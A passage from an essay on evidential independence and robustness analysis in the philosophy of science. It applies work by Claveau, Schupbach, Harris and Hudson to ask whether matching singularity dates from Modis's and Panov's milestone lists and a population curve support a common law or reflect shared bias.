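The milestone lists do not meet the second condition. If the law is false and Modis's list gives 2029 only because of when he lived and how he chose his events, Panov's list is likely to give a similar date for similar reasons.

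In the early 2000s, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to the intuition that two independent sources are better than one source consulted twice. In their model, a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random. If a source we distrust gives the same unlikely answer twice, we may start to think it isn't answering at random.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science are usually biased rather than random. For example, recalculating a misleading statistic on the same computer gives the same misleading result. He therefore changes the model so that an unreliable source always gives the same answer, whatever the truth.

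Suppose we think a hypothesis is 50% likely. Each source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 10% chance of supporting the hypothesis. The table compares the two models using these made-up numbers.

| Reports in favour of the hypothesis | Confidence in the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| One | 68% |
| Two, from independent sources | 82% |
| Two from one source, which answers at random if unreliable | 92% |
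| Two from one source, which has a fixed bias if unreliable | 68% |

If a compiler's viewpoint around 2000 completely determined the singularity date, a second compiler with the same viewpoint would add no evidence. Modis and Panov are a less extreme case, because they chose many different events and the gaps between their recent events could have differed more than they did. The second of their dates therefore adds some evidence, but less than an independent date would.

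A second test that is only partly independent of the first can still be very useful if it changes the part under suspicion. In 2011 a group of physicists called OPERA reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau argues that repeating the experiment with the same equipment would have impressed nobody, since critics suspected the equipment was faulty. Another group, ICARUS, measured the same neutrino beam with a different detector. That could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector, and such a fault turned out to be the cause.

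When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, he found that more independence could sometimes mean less support, but only for sources we have good reason to distrust. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier later found exceptions even for sources that are probably reliable, and concluded that the preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Philosophers still disagree about how to measure partial independence, and some of the exceptions may depend on the measure. None of this does much to strengthen the evidence from matching milestone dates, since a fixed bias shared by both lists would still produce the match.

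### Robustness as ruling out rivals

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to independence. He argues that in good scientific practice, a new result is valuable when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier results did not.

His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. Brown thought the motion might be peculiar to that species, so he tried other pollens, and they moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, but when he tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, they also moved. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin cited such experiments as evidence for Einstein's explanation that moving molecules in the water were pushing the particles.

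Most of these experiments were very similar, and many of the same faults could have affected all of them. They still strengthened the case, because each changed the feature that a rival explanation depended on. The likelihood ratio was high for motion in a piece of stone, which was almost certain if molecules were the cause and almost impossible if a vital force was.

Scientists can also use this method to expose an artefact. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, which biologists named the mesosome. Whether it appeared depended on how scientists had prepared the sample, so they concluded that the preparation was creating it. More images of samples prepared in the same way would have agreed with one another without showing whether mesosomes existed.

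Ruling out a rival explanation raises confidence in the favoured one more if the rival was more plausible. Suppose we give the favoured explanation a probability of 40%, a rival 40% and everything else 20%. If a new result eliminates the rival and is equally probable under the other explanations, confidence in the favoured one rises to 67%. If the rival had started at 5% and everything else at 55%, the same result would raise that confidence from 40% to only 42%.

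### Objections to arguments from agreement

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but not for many comparisons between models. Climate models, for instance, represent clouds in incompatible ways. If these differences matter, the models cannot all be right for the right reasons. If they don't, we already expect the models to agree, so their agreement cannot rule out a rival explanation.

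Harris illustrates the problem with a detective and two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In one room, everyone has agreed in advance to give the same answer, whether or not they saw it. After questioning one of them, the detective learns nothing from the rest. Milestone lists would be like this if the compilers' habits completely determined the singularity date.

In the other room, the detective knows that exactly one person saw the murder but not which one. If everyone in the room names the same suspect without collusion or bias, the actual witness must have named that suspect too. Agreement clearly helps here, but Schupbach's account cannot explain why, because they cannot all be right for the right reason.

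The second room suggests a better defence of the milestone dates, but we would need some other reason to think that either Modis's or Panov's list is correct, whereas the detective knows that one person in the room saw the murder. Modis and Panov chose different events for much of the history of life, so their lists can't both be the correct record of its major turning points. If we knew that one of them was correct, it would hardly matter which, because both give nearly the same date.

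Hudson (2026) goes further in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* and rejects arguments from agreement altogether. He argues that if we assume a claim is true, even trivial variations of one experiment count as independent. A scientist could then raise support for the claim to its maximum by repeating the experiment with tiny changes, without doing anything worthwhile.

This objection is too sweeping, because Fitelson's condition also has to hold if the claim is false. Trivial variations normally fail that requirement, since the same fault would affect all of them. Hudson explains the problem more convincingly. He says that methods can agree because of common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim. A compiler's viewpoint and habits of grouping milestones would be such causes.

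### What each result rules out

The agreement between the singularity dates depends on Panov's list, on one person fitting the same curve to both lists, and on the 1960 population curve. The table applies Schupbach's test to each. "Analytic freedom" means the choices compilers and forecasters can make when selecting events, dating them and fitting a curve.

| Rival explanation | Panov's list as a second list | One person fitting the same curve to both lists | Population curve |
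|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | largely rules it out | no help | rules it out for the population date, which came first |
| Chance | makes it less likely | no help, since other methods give dates 11 to 22 years apart | makes it a little less likely |
| Shared chronology | doesn't rule it out | no help | rules it out for the population date only |
| Present anchoring | doesn't rule it out | no help | largely rules it out for the population date only |
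| Analytic freedom | doesn't rule it out | rules out separate choices of formula, but not choices of events | reduces it, though other curves give other dates |

Panov's list is most useful as evidence that the agreement doesn't come from copying, because many of its events and dates differ from Modis's. It provides almost no evidence against present anchoring, since both men were looking back from about 2000.

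Korotayev used the same curve for each list, which removes the worry that each compiler had picked a formula to get the date he wanted. But the shared curve is part of how he obtained dates within two years of each other, so it can't count as further confirmation of that match.

Although the population curve seems like the best answer to present anchoring because it involves no milestones, Schupbach's test also requires the rival explanation to make the new result unlikely. Present anchoring concerns how people compile milestone lists, so it gives no reason to expect a different date from population figures. It makes a match between the two kinds of date unlikely only in the sense that the match would be a coincidence.

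That coincidence would not be very surprising. If anchoring could have put a milestone date anywhere between 2011 and 2040, the date had about a one-in-three chance of falling within five years of 2027. If we again assume that the probability of such a match is 0.5 when one law governs both population and milestones, agreement with the population curve favours that law over anchoring by only about three to two. Even that ratio may be too high, because the population no longer follows the curve.

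By Schupbach's reasoning, ruling out copying also adds little support for the law, because few people familiar with the lists would have thought copying likely. Present anchoring is a much more serious rival explanation, so ruling it out would support the law far more.
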